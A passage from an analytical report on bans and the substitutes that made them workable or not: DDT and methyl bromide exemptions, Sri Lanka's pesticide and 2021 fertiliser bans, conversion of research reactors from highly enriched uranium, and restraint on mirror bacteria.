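A car maker that gave up CFCs could add the small extra cost to the price of a car, but a malaria programme with a fixed budget has to protect fewer people when costs rise. If the cost per person rises by 16% to 24%, the same money covers 14% to 20% fewer people, and some of those left out will catch malaria. Money is already short. The world spent $4 billion on malaria control in 2023, less than half of what WHO's targets required, and the United States cut its aid in 2025. The best argument for the exemption is that an alternative a rich country would consider affordable could lead to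 more deaths in a poor one.

India, South Africa and Zimbabwe were the only countries that used DDT in 2023, the latest year for which van den Berg and colleagues give a count. India, by far the largest user until recently, said it would stop in April 2025. It is the only country that still makes DDT, and it planned to keep making it for export. Twenty-one countries have at some time joined the register of those that may use or produce DDT, and eight have withdrawn. Some of the rest, such as Eswatini, no longer use it but want to keep it for emergencies.

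Resistance also accounted for much of the move away from DDT. Ethiopia used 1,445 tonnes of DDT in 2008 and changed to another insecticide the next year, after its main malaria mosquito had become resistant. For the same reason, India stopped using DDT against sandflies, which spread another disease.

Health programmes also have more alternatives now. The number of WHO-approved active ingredients for spraying walls rose from five in 2004 to ten in 2024, and manufacturers developed bed nets that combine two insecticides. Researchers were mainly trying to overcome resistance to pyrethroids, and they called for new insecticides in 2002, before the treaty came into force, so the restriction on DDT does not deserve most of the credit.

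An expert group reviews the need for DDT every two years, but each country decides for itself whether to use it. Van den Berg and colleagues, most of whom belong to that group, think the phase-out could have gone faster if countries had received individual help earlier. In 2025 the treaty's members concluded that some countries might still need DDT, though "only in very specific settings", according to the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*. The members will reconsider the question in 2027.

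### The critical-use test for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers inject into the soil under plastic sheets before planting. It kills fungi, worms and weeds in one treatment, and strawberry growers in particular depended on it. It also destroys ozone, so governments brought it under the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for critical uses and some treatments of traded goods.

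A critical-use exemption goes through these steps:

1. Growers apply to their own government. In the United States they apply to the EPA, with a deadline of 15 September each year.
2. The government has to determine that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption". It also has to determine that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local conditions.
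3. The government sends a nomination to the Ozone Secretariat, usually for use in the following year.
4. An international committee of specialists examines it. They check that the growers are keeping use and emissions as low as they can, that existing stocks cannot meet the need, and that somebody is working on alternatives. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing.
5. The parties to the Protocol, meeting together, set a tonnage.
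6. The government licenses that amount and reports how much growers used and how much is left.

The committee has standard assumptions that let it rely less on what applicants say. For instance, it assumes that growers can cover the soil with a plastic film that holds the gas in, so a smaller dose is enough. A government that asks for more has to explain why its growers cannot do this.

The nominating country, not the committee, decides whether a market would be disrupted. On the American form, the U.S. Department of State could make that determination by ticking a box marked "yes". A specialist can dispute a claim about fungi more easily than a government's opinion of its own strawberry market.

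### Whether the exemptions became a loophole

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the amounts that industrialised countries requested and received each year. The 2025 figure was then still a recommendation, which the parties later approved.

| Year of use | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Approved for the United States |
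|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

The exemptions shrank by 98% between 2005 and 2016. Developing countries' exemptions started later and also fell, from 388 tonnes in 2016 to 19 in 2023. No country asked for an exemption in 2026. On this record, the critical-use exemption delayed completion of the ban but did not prevent it.

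In the early years the exemption looked more like a loophole. The parties approved at least 80% of the amount requested in every year up to 2016, so most of the decline came from governments asking for less. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the entire American exemption for 2005, although the rules allow new production only if existing stocks are insufficient. The committee points out that stocks belong to private firms, which may be holding them for other customers or other permitted uses. That explains some of the surplus, but it is hard to believe that growers needed so much new gas when stocks were this large.

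The European Union had an exemption for 4,393 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005 and none by 2009, while the United States continued to have exemptions until 2016. American growers may have had worse pests or fewer approved alternatives, or their government may have been more willing to accept their word. The reason can't be determined from the totals, but they do show that some governments stopped claiming "no feasible alternative" much sooner than others.

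The larger gap in the ban is the exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which are treatments that keep pests out of traded goods. These uses do not have to pass a critical-use test. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) puts them at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half of the peak critical-use exemption, and says that the concentration of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling. The United States is the only country that counts fumigating the soil of plant nurseries as quarantine. Growers elsewhere had to pass the critical-use test to do this, and eventually had to stop.

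Some quarantine treatments continue partly because the importing country will not accept any replacement, not just because of the lack of a test. For pre-shipment treatment, however, the panel considers several alternatives safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective. But one common substitute, sulfuryl fluoride, warms the climate thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide.

### Who decides that an alternative is good enough

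The Montreal Protocol has a stricter test for most of the other chemicals it controls. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. Both tests require the lack of an alternative, but they differ in how important the use must be. An asthma inhaler could pass the essential-use test, but strawberries could not, because society can function without them, even though a shortage can disrupt the strawberry market.

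Whether an alternative is feasible depends partly on how much someone is willing to lose. Suppose a field earns 100 and costs 90 to farm, leaving the grower a profit of 10. An alternative that costs the same but reduces the yield by 2% cuts the profit by a fifth. If it reduces the yield by 10%, the profit is gone, even though 90% of the fruit is still there. The alternative works in both cases, and someone concerned with food supply would call it good enough, but a grower facing the 10% loss would not.

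The answer also depends on a forecast. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* (Wolverton, 2014) compares the EPA's cost estimates for Californian strawberries with what happened later, and identifies the assumed loss of yield as a key input. Growers know their fields best, but they gain from a high estimate of that loss and bear almost none of the damage to the ozone layer. A regulator that wants a ban may be tempted to underestimate the loss. The DDT hearing at least let each side question the other's witnesses, and a court later reviewed the decision.

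Sometimes a substitute exists but local rules prevent its use. A strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island received methyl bromide exemptions for two decades. Nurseries elsewhere in Canada could use chloropicrin, another fumigant, but the island's government would not allow it on its own because it feared for the groundwater. The methyl bromide product it did allow was one-third chloropicrin. The nursery had tested wells since 2015 and never detected either chemical. The international committee thought chloropicrin could work if the island permitted it, but had no power to overrule the island. *List of Critical Uses* shows that some California nurseries qualified for exemptions partly because their area had reached its legal limit for a different fumigant.

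These local rules may have been sensible, since replacing a chemical with one that poisons drinking water does little good. But a government that forbids a substitute can then truthfully report that no substitute is available. The nursery finally switched to growing plants indoors without soil, a method it had tried for years and the committee considered suitable. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's promise not to request an exemption for 2026.

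Two features of the critical-use test limited the conflict of interest, though no arrangement removes it. Exemptions lasted one year, so a government had to repeat its claim in public and answer new questions each time. The government also had to show that somebody was looking for an alternative, which users have little reason to do under a permanent exemption. The EPA had required the same for the pea leaf weevil.

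New Zealand's ports fumigate export logs with methyl bromide, an exempt quarantine use that needs no international approval. After the country tightened its limit on methyl bromide in the air, the cost of using the gas doubled. Exporters stripped the bark from logs, used phosphine in ships' holds or captured the methyl bromide after treatment, and reported consumption fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. Part of that fall came from fumigating logs on arrival in India instead.

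## Two kinds of pesticide ban in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka has banned pesticides in two ways that did not rely on exemptions. From the mid-1980s it withdrew the most poisonous pesticides a few at a time and left the rest on sale. In 2021 it stopped imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides within about two weeks. The early bans lasted, but the government lifted the 2021 ban after less than seven months.

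### Withdrawing the most poisonous products

In 1995 Sri Lanka's suicide rate was 47 per 100,000 people, one of the highest in the world, and pesticide poisoning accounted for about 80% of the deaths. Many farming families kept pesticides at home. Most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, so survival depends largely on which product is within reach. A ban can save lives even if just as many people poison themselves. Among 1,000 people who swallow pesticides, for example, deaths would fall from 110 to 40 if the share of poisonings that are fatal fell from 11% to 4%.

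In the mid-1980s, the government banned parathion and methyl parathion, the organophosphate that had replaced DDT on American cotton. It banned the last of the most toxic class of organophosphates in 1995. Farmers turned to endosulfan, which caused an epidemic of severe poisonings. The government corrected this regrettable substitution within three years by banning endosulfan in 1998. Between 2008 and 2011, it phased out the insecticides dimethoate and fenthion and the weedkiller paraquat by cutting import quotas by a third each year.

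The Ministry of Agriculture coordinated the bans of the 1990s and took account of farmers' need for an affordable insecticide for each crop. In *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008) examined whether harvests fell afterwards. They compared Sri Lanka's yields of cereals, pulses and root crops from 1980 to 2005 with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and examined yields of rice and 13 vegetables from 1990 to 2003. Yields did not visibly fall after the bans of 1995 and 1998. The cost of growing rice rose 2.5-fold between 1990 and 2003, but it did not jump at the time of the bans, and the currency lost value at about the same rate.

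The organophosphates banned in 1995 had made up 60% to 75% of the country's organophosphate imports in 1988–1990. But Manuweera and colleagues judged the effect on yields by eye, so they could have missed a loss of a few per cent, and Manuweera worked for the country's pesticide regulator. They also point out that people often overestimate how much insecticide rice needs. The bans may have had little effect on yields because the substitutes were good, because the insecticides had protected crops less than farmers thought, or both.

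### How many deaths the bans prevented

By 2005 the suicide rate had fallen to 24 per 100,000. Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, cite an estimate that the rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives. They credit most of this to pesticide regulation, but the estimate also counts any part of the decline that had other causes. Pearson, Zwi and colleagues (2015), in *Policymaking 'under the radar'*, mention better transport and medical treatment as possible causes. They add that over 30 years the decline followed pesticide regulation more closely than it followed employment, divorce, civil conflict or total pesticide use.

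The evidence is better for the bans of 2008 to 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to project the 2001–2010 trend forward and compared it with actual deaths. In 2015 there were 937 (51%) fewer pesticide suicides than expected. There were 394 more suicides by other methods than expected, so some people had probably switched method, but the total was still 495 lower than expected (95% confidence interval 191 to 828). The estimated fall in pesticide suicides depends on the starting date, and was 71% by 2015 when counted from 2008, the year the phase-out began.

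Unemployment was falling and health care was improving in these years, but Knipe and colleagues argue that neither could explain such an abrupt drop. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly abrupt change in the records of 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. Among patients who had swallowed a pesticide, the share who died fell from 10.9% before the bans to 3.9% afterwards. The risk of death dropped by 67% after allowing for the existing trend. The study has no control group, because the bans applied to the whole country, and the number of participating hospitals changed over time.

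Restrictions on four much less toxic pesticides took effect from 2015, for reasons unrelated to self-poisoning. At the same hospitals, the share of poisonings that involved pesticides did not fall, and the risk of death was about twice what the trend predicted, though still lower than before 2008. Noghrehchi and colleagues suspect that some people swallowed a more dangerous product instead. If so, a ban saves lives only when the products left on sale are safer than the one it removes.

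The bans of 2008 to 2011 probably caused most of the fall in pesticide deaths that followed, and the fall in suicides overall was about half as large. Pesticide bans were probably also the main cause of the longer decline since 1995, but their exact share is unknown. Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues (2024) found in *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022* that pesticide suicides were still falling, but that the overall suicide rate among men had been rising since 2016 because of other methods.

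### The ban of 2021

Sri Lanka had planned to move slowly towards organic farming. As late as September 2020 the agriculture minister spoke of raising the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% within three years. On 22 April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. The cabinet approved it on 27 April, and it became law on 6 May. Farmers could use up existing stocks, but the country imported more than 95% of its fertiliser, and shops soon ran out.

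The ban's official purpose was to protect public health, above all from a kidney disease of unknown cause that is common in some farming districts. In *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found nothing that justified a nationwide ban. The government was also short of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports and subsidies cost it about $400 million a year.

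The government expected farmers to use compost and manure instead, which contain much less nitrogen than synthetic fertiliser. A farmer needs about 2.4 tonnes of good compost to replace 100 kilograms of urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser. Imported urea had supplied rice fields with about 65,500 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Drechsel and colleagues estimated how much of this the country could replace if rice farmers received all the available compost, manure and rice straw. Their cost figures imply a shortfall of about 54,000 tonnes, or more than 80%. This understates the problem, because the estimate leaves nothing for tea, coconut or rubber and is based on the assumption that crops can use organic nitrogen as readily as synthetic.

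The ban prompted people to produce more organic fertiliser. By the end of 2021 more than 200 firms had registered as makers, and in one survey the share of rice farmers using it rose from 13% to 89%. But 95% of the farmers who started making compost could not produce the recommended amount, and some suppliers sold mud from reservoirs as fertiliser. Compost makers were competing for a limited supply of dung and plant waste, which they could not increase much in one season. Companies facing restrictions on CFCs, by contrast, could develop new chemicals and processes.

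Imports did not fill the gap either. The authorities rejected a 99,000-tonne order of seaweed fertiliser from China because of worries about microbes. Covering the rice shortfall with that product would have cost about $272 million a year, while all the urea that rice had needed before cost $114 million. The substitute would therefore have used more foreign currency than the ban on urea saved.

*The ban overkill* (2021), published by the food policy institute IFPRI in the month the ban began, warned that organic fertiliser was an imperfect substitute and that the likely loss of production needed to be studied first. The failure was therefore foreseeable, at least in outline.

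### Rice, tea and the currency crisis

Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026), in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser*, found that fertiliser imports fell by more than 99% within four months. After accounting for the weather, they found that rice yields in the main season, from September to March, fell by about 25%. An earlier version of their research, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023), put the fall at 32%. Tea yields also fell. Over the following year, foreign sales by exporters of the crops that need the most fertiliser fell by 35% relative to those of other agricultural exporters.

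Rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 tonnes in 2021, according to Global Press Journal. More than 90% of the 2021 imports arrived in November and December, before the main harvest, so buyers were presumably preparing for a shortage that was still developing. Farmers protested and the plantation companies lobbied hard, and the government lifted the ban on 24 November.

Sri Lanka was already in an economic crisis, which tax cuts in 2019 and the loss of tourism during the pandemic had made worse. It defaulted on its debt in May 2022. The comparison between exporters removes much of the crisis's effect, because all of them faced it. The rice figures are harder to interpret, because even without a ban, a country running out of foreign currency might have bought less fertiliser, especially as world prices were rising. But fertiliser made up only 1.6% of imports, according to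 *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (2026), also by Ghose and colleagues, so the government could have given it priority. The ban probably caused most of the loss in the 2021–22 main season.

Later losses were due more to the crisis than to the ban. After the ban ended, neither the government nor private importers could provide the bank guarantees they needed to buy fertiliser. Supplies recovered slowly in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan.

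The ban did little for the currency shortage. In Ghose and colleagues' model, it cut the import bill by $1.25 billion, but lost exports cancelled 48% of the saving. They estimate that the average welfare loss was equivalent to a 7.3% fall in income. Farmers lost about 19.5%, while workers who could change jobs lost 0.7%. The 2023 version put the average loss at only 1.5%, so these figures depend heavily on the model.

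All these estimates concern fertiliser. Pesticide prices rose by 67%, and at least 73% of the farmers in one survey reported more insects, disease and weeds. But Drechsel and colleagues found no data on how much the pesticide ban reduced yields. According to Manuweera and colleagues, Sri Lanka's rice yields depend mainly on water, soil nutrients and the variety of rice, and much less on pests. The 2021 ban may therefore have had different effects from the early bans mostly because it also covered fertiliser.

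### Substitutes, breadth, speed and politics

The contrast suggests that a sudden ban on an essential input does not last without an adequate replacement. But the 2021 ban was also much broader and faster than the early ones, and it had a different political origin. A ban on glyphosate, the world's most common weedkiller, helps separate the effects of these differences.

| Ban | Replacement | Notice | Outcome |
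|---|---|---|---|
| Highly toxic insecticides, 1995 and 1998 | Other insecticides for each crop | Phased | Lasted |
| Dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat, 2008–2011 | Other pesticides, including glyphosate | Three years | Lasted |
| Glyphosate, 2015 | Nothing as cheap | About a month | Partly lifted in 2018, fully in 2022 |
| All synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, 2021 | Far too little organic fertiliser | Two weeks | Lifted after six and a half months |

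*The politics of glyphosate regulation* (Dorlach and Gunasekara, 2023) traces the 2015 ban to President Maithripala Sirisena's promise to a small Buddhist party in return for its support. A Sri Lankan researcher had blamed glyphosate for the kidney disease, but experts convened by the World Health Organization in 2016 found the evidence inconclusive. The paraquat ban had made farmers more dependent on glyphosate, so the government was now banning paraquat's substitute. Weeding became more expensive and a black market developed. Tea planters reportedly turned to another weedkiller, whose residues led Japan to reject several shipments of tea. In 2018 the government let tea and rubber growers use glyphosate again.

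The glyphosate ban covered a single product, so even a narrow ban can fail. But rice farmers, who were less organised than the tea planters, remained under the ban until 2022. A ban without a good substitute can evidently last for years if the loss is moderate and the people who bear it have little influence. In 2021 the loss was much larger and affected both the country's main food and its main export crop.

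A slower ban would have done less damage, but it would not have made a complete switch to organic fertiliser possible. Drechsel and colleagues also modelled a transition from 2021 to 2025 with heavy investment in collecting waste, and their costs still imply a shortfall of about 32,000 tonnes of nitrogen for rice alone. Bhutan tried for nearly 20 years to become fully organic and failed. But a gradual policy could have stopped when organic supplies ran out, and it might also have kept farmers' goodwill. Land & Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?* describes a 2018 survey in which farmers in southern districts agreed that organic methods were good for health and soils. In a 2022 survey, only 1% of farmers wanted to farm completely organically.

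The influence of politics is harder to isolate. Technical officials designed the early bans using hospital data, while presidents imposed the bans of 2015 and 2021 on much weaker evidence of harm. Better evidence might have made farmers more willing to accept the later bans. But farmers and planters opposed both largely because they had no good replacement for the banned chemicals, so political support depended partly on the substitutes available.

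Comparing bans within one country holds factors such as soils, main crops and dependence on imports roughly constant. But it cannot show how much each difference between the bans mattered, because the two bans without adequate substitutes were also the two that presidents imposed suddenly. Evidence that targeted bans reduce deaths also comes from other countries. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 23 studies of pesticide restrictions in 15 countries, and pesticide suicides fell in 19 of those studies. The 2021 ban has no comparable set of cases, since Sri Lanka was the first country to attempt such a ban.

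## Safer versions of the same technology: reactor fuel and mirror molecules

Sri Lankan farmers who lost synthetic fertiliser had to use a different material, and there was far too little of it. Scientists who run research reactors have faced a smaller change, because they could keep their reactors and go on using uranium, as long as it was a kind that does not make a practical bomb. Similarly, biologists can give up mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and still make the mirror-image molecules.

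### Bomb material in research reactors

A research reactor produces neutrons rather than electricity. Scientists use them to study materials, test reactor parts and make radioactive isotopes for medicine. The neutrons come from splitting uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, which lets a small core produce a more intense flow of neutrons. Many research reactors therefore ran on uranium enriched to about 93% uranium-235.

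The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American effort to replace this fuel, worries that someone could use the material in an improvised nuclear device. Many research reactors are on university campuses, which are harder to guard than a weapons plant.

By convention, uranium is highly enriched (HEU) if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, and low-enriched (LEU) below that. The lower the share, the more uranium a bomb needs, and below 20% the bomb would be too large to be practical, though nothing changes abruptly at that point. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work of reaching weapons grade, so a country with its own enrichment plant could turn some LEU fuels into bomb material fairly quickly. Switching to LEU therefore protects mainly against thieves who have no such plant.

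### Denser fuel

In 1978 the US Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme, based at Argonne National Laboratory. According to a 1997 status paper by the laboratory, the programme aimed to switch reactors to low-enriched uranium (LEU) without significant penalties in experiments, cost or safety.

The main difficulty was space. The amount of uranium-235 in a piece of fuel depends on two things:

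*uranium-235 per cm³ = uranium per cm³ × share of uranium-235*

If the share of uranium-235 in the fuel drops from 93% to just under 20%, a core of the same size needs almost five times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235. The old fuel held 0.8 to 1.6 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Summary report on fuel development and miniplate fabrication for the RERTR Program*. Argonne's researchers made test plates from powdered uranium silicide, a denser compound, and the new fuel elements could hold up to 7 grams per cubic centimetre.

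The US nuclear regulator approved silicide fuel with up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and Argonne National Laboratory records a successful whole-core trial at Oak Ridge in 1987. By the formula above, 4.8 grams of LEU contain as much uranium-235 as about 1 gram of the old fuel, which was enough for many reactors. But a reactor whose old fuel held 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre would need about 7.5 grams of LEU in the same volume, and slightly more in practice, because the additional uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

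Conversion usually means losing those absorbed neutrons, which experiments could otherwise have used. The size of the loss depends on the design of each reactor. The reactors with the most to lose have waited to convert, so those that have converted are a favourable sample. An engineer quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* says it takes "a lot of creative engineering" to get a similar capacity from LEU in a space designed for HEU.

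### The export law of 1992

By 1992 many reactors could have switched, but an operator who was content with HEU had little reason to spend money on converting. The United States supplied much of the fuel, and Congress used this to put pressure on foreign operators. The provision is known as the Schumer Amendment, after its sponsor, Charles Schumer. Argonne National Laboratory's text of the *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* sets three conditions for exporting HEU to a research reactor:

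1. The reactor cannot use any existing LEU fuel.
2. The operator promises to switch as soon as it can use one.
3. The US government is actively developing a fuel for that reactor.

Without the promise, an operator who preferred HEU would have gained from every delay in developing the alternative. The third condition also put pressure on the American government, which could no longer legally export the fuel if it stopped paying for the research.

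The law also defines when a reactor "can use" a fuel. The American programme must have approved the fuel, and the fuel must permit "the large majority" of experiments and isotope production without a large percentage increase in running costs. If 90 of a reactor's 100 planned experiments could go ahead on LEU at about the same cost, the operator would probably have to switch and lose the other ten. Operators had less influence over this test than growers had over the critical-use test for methyl bromide, because the organisation developing the substitute decided whether it was ready. That organisation could be too optimistic about its own product, but it could not profit by pretending that no substitute existed.

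The law's export condition could not make reactors convert if they got their uranium from other suppliers. Physics Today reported shortly before March 2018 that only two reactors outside the United States still ran on American HEU. The International Atomic Energy Agency counted 72 reactors still using HEU worldwide at roughly the same time, so most of them must have had another supplier.

### Conversions, closures and holdouts

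The highest published count of facilities that have stopped using highly enriched uranium (HEU) is 111, which NNSA reached when Kyoto University finished converting its critical assembly, a low-power reactor for testing different arrangements of fuel. The total seems to include five plants that make medical isotopes, because NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* divides an earlier total of 109 into 104 reactors and five such plants. That would leave 106 reactors. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) reports that the Department of Energy had identified 200 HEU-fuelled reactors in all, so a little more than half have stopped using HEU.

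Many of these reactors never received a substitute fuel. The American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* gives an earlier count of 71 conversions and 31 permanent closures. Closing a reactor can remove the danger, but it is evidence for the value of a substitute only if the work moved to a safer reactor. The fuel may also remain after the closure. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that American teams had to remove enriched uranium from a closed Venezuelan reactor built in the 1960s.

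Converting can be slow even when the fuel exists. The Kyoto assembly stopped running in 2021, when its used HEU left the site, and in November 2024 NNSA announced that the first of the assembly's three cores had been converted. Designing, transporting and licensing the new fuel caused the delay, which left researchers without the machine for at least three years.

Most of the remaining reactors are harder to convert. Six high-performance reactors in the United States need more uranium-235 per cubic centimetre than silicide LEU can provide. Engineers are developing a solid alloy of uranium and molybdenum for them, but progress has been slow. The programme once planned to approve a different uranium-molybdenum fuel, made from powder, by the end of 2003. In 2024 NNSA still expected four more years of test irradiation for the solid alloy. When Physics Today reported on the remaining reactors,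 the last of the six was due to convert in 2032.

The two reactors abroad that still used American HEU were Belgium's BR2 and the Institut Laue–Langevin's neutron source in France. Engineers in Kazakhstan have made experimental LEU fuel assemblies for the IGR reactor (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program*, 2026), but they have not yet converted the reactor.

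The US Navy is not part of the programme. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, confirmed in August 2026 that HEU still powers American submarines and aircraft carriers. A submarine has little room for a reactor, and HEU lets the navy run one for decades without refuelling. France runs its nuclear submarines on LEU and refuels them more often, so a substitute exists. The American government has imposed a loss of performance on foreign scientists that it has not accepted for its own fleet.

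### Medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m in scans of the heart, bones and other organs. It comes from molybdenum-99, which decays within days, so nobody can stockpile it. Producers make molybdenum-99 by putting uranium targets in a reactor, and for decades the main producers used HEU targets. The 1992 law covered targets as well as fuel.

Producers objected that a rule meant to prevent the making of nuclear bombs might also cut off the supply of drugs used in medical scans. In the June 2005 debate on the *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, Senator Richard Burr (2005) argued that the health of the American public should come first and that losing these drugs would greatly harm diagnosis. Schumer opposed any relaxation of the rule, but Congress sided with Burr. The current law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2160d*, still has an exception to the 1992 conditions.

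Burr had a reasonable point that a failure would be more serious in medicine than in research, since a patient may need a scan this week, while a physicist who loses some neutrons can run the experiment for longer. But the exception also removed much of the pressure on producers to switch to LEU targets, although Argonne's programme was developing ways to make the same isotopes from them.

In 2012 Congress set an end date for exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for isotope production. An emergency clause, reproduced on CustomsMobile, lets the restriction lapse for up to 12 months if the energy secretary certifies that HEU is the only effective temporary way to get enough molybdenum-99 and Congress passes a resolution agreeing. A Canadian reactor that had long made the isotope with American HEU was due to close permanently in March 2018. Like the exemptions for methyl bromide, this kind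 of exception delayed the switch without preventing it.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, or chirality. Such a molecule has the same atoms as its mirror image, but the two differ in shape like left and right gloves, so they do not fit the same molecules. Every known organism builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, says it might take another 10 to 30 years.

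Biologists used to find the idea of making mirror bacteria attractive. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested it as a project for the US National Science Foundation. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make new drugs. No immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. The foundation then made two grants totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

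In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that immune systems recognise most microbes by the shape of their molecules and might largely fail to respond to mirror ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author, had received part of the foundation's funding.

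They also considered a safer mirror bacterium that depends on nutrients found only in a laboratory. They rejected it because it might escape through evolution or human error, and because someone else could remove the safeguards fairly easily once it existed. Low-enriched uranium is safer because a thief cannot enrich it further without a large plant. A mirror bacterium with safeguards has no comparable barrier, so the technology's benefits have to come from something that cannot reproduce.

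### How much chemists can supply

Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to react against them, so a dose can last longer. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror bacteria might help to manufacture these molecules, but that chemists can make them by other means. They recommend no new restrictions on the molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly says that advances in chemical synthesis could provide enough for medical needs. Some have also proposed using living mirror cells to deliver treatment inside the body, but WHO doubts that this would work well, given how hard it is to make such treatments from ordinary bacteria.

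This substitute is already in use for small molecules. Dozens of mirror drug candidates are in development, according to Ting Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules. Larger molecules are much harder to make. Zhu's group took nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, which he believed was the longest mirror protein chain anyone had reported. WHO's statement is partly a forecast, because today's chemistry could not supply large mirror proteins by the kilogram if medicine came to need them.

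Zhu's preferred solution is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in every cell, and a mirror one could build mirror proteins in a test tube, without living cells. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery drastically. His group has worked on a simplified version since 2016, but it is still years away and would make only small proteins. A mirror ribosome would improve the substitute, but it would also remove an obstacle to building a mirror organism, whereas the denser reactor fuel did not bring anyone closer to a bomb.

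### Disagreement about the risk

Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but thinks mirror life is far beyond present science. He compares restricting basic research now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Some sceptics expect the immune system to cope better than the warning suggests, because certain sugars occur in both left- and right-handed forms and immune cells recognise both.

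Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-author of the warning, replies that nobody has seriously refuted the main hypothesis and that the uncertainty is mostly about which mirror bacterium would be worst. But *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the record of a September 2025 workshop, lists basic open questions, including whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all. Scientists can answer some of these without building anything dangerous, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, while the evidence on immune evasion is less certain.

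Uncertainty about the risk does not by itself justify going ahead. Suppose mirror bacteria would be worth $100 billion and chemistry could supply 80% of that value. Forgoing them would then cost $20 billion. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's output, forgoing them is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%. Without the substitute, the threshold would be 0.1%. The figures are invented, but when the possible harm is this large, restraint makes sense even at a very low probability, with or without a substitute. The substitute matters more for persuading people like Zhu, who do not accept that the danger is so large.

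### Where permitted research ends

The scientists involved mostly agree about the two ends of the range and disagree about the middle.

| Research | Adamala and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror molecules for drugs and sensors | No new restrictions | Continue |
| Mirror ribosome | No joint position; Adamala herself would stop here | Continue |
| Building an ordinary cell from parts | Mostly continue | Continue, and review the rules after the first success |
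| A complete set of genes or proteins for a mirror cell | Prevent | No separate rule proposed |
| Mirror bacterium | Do not permit | Prevent harmful ones |

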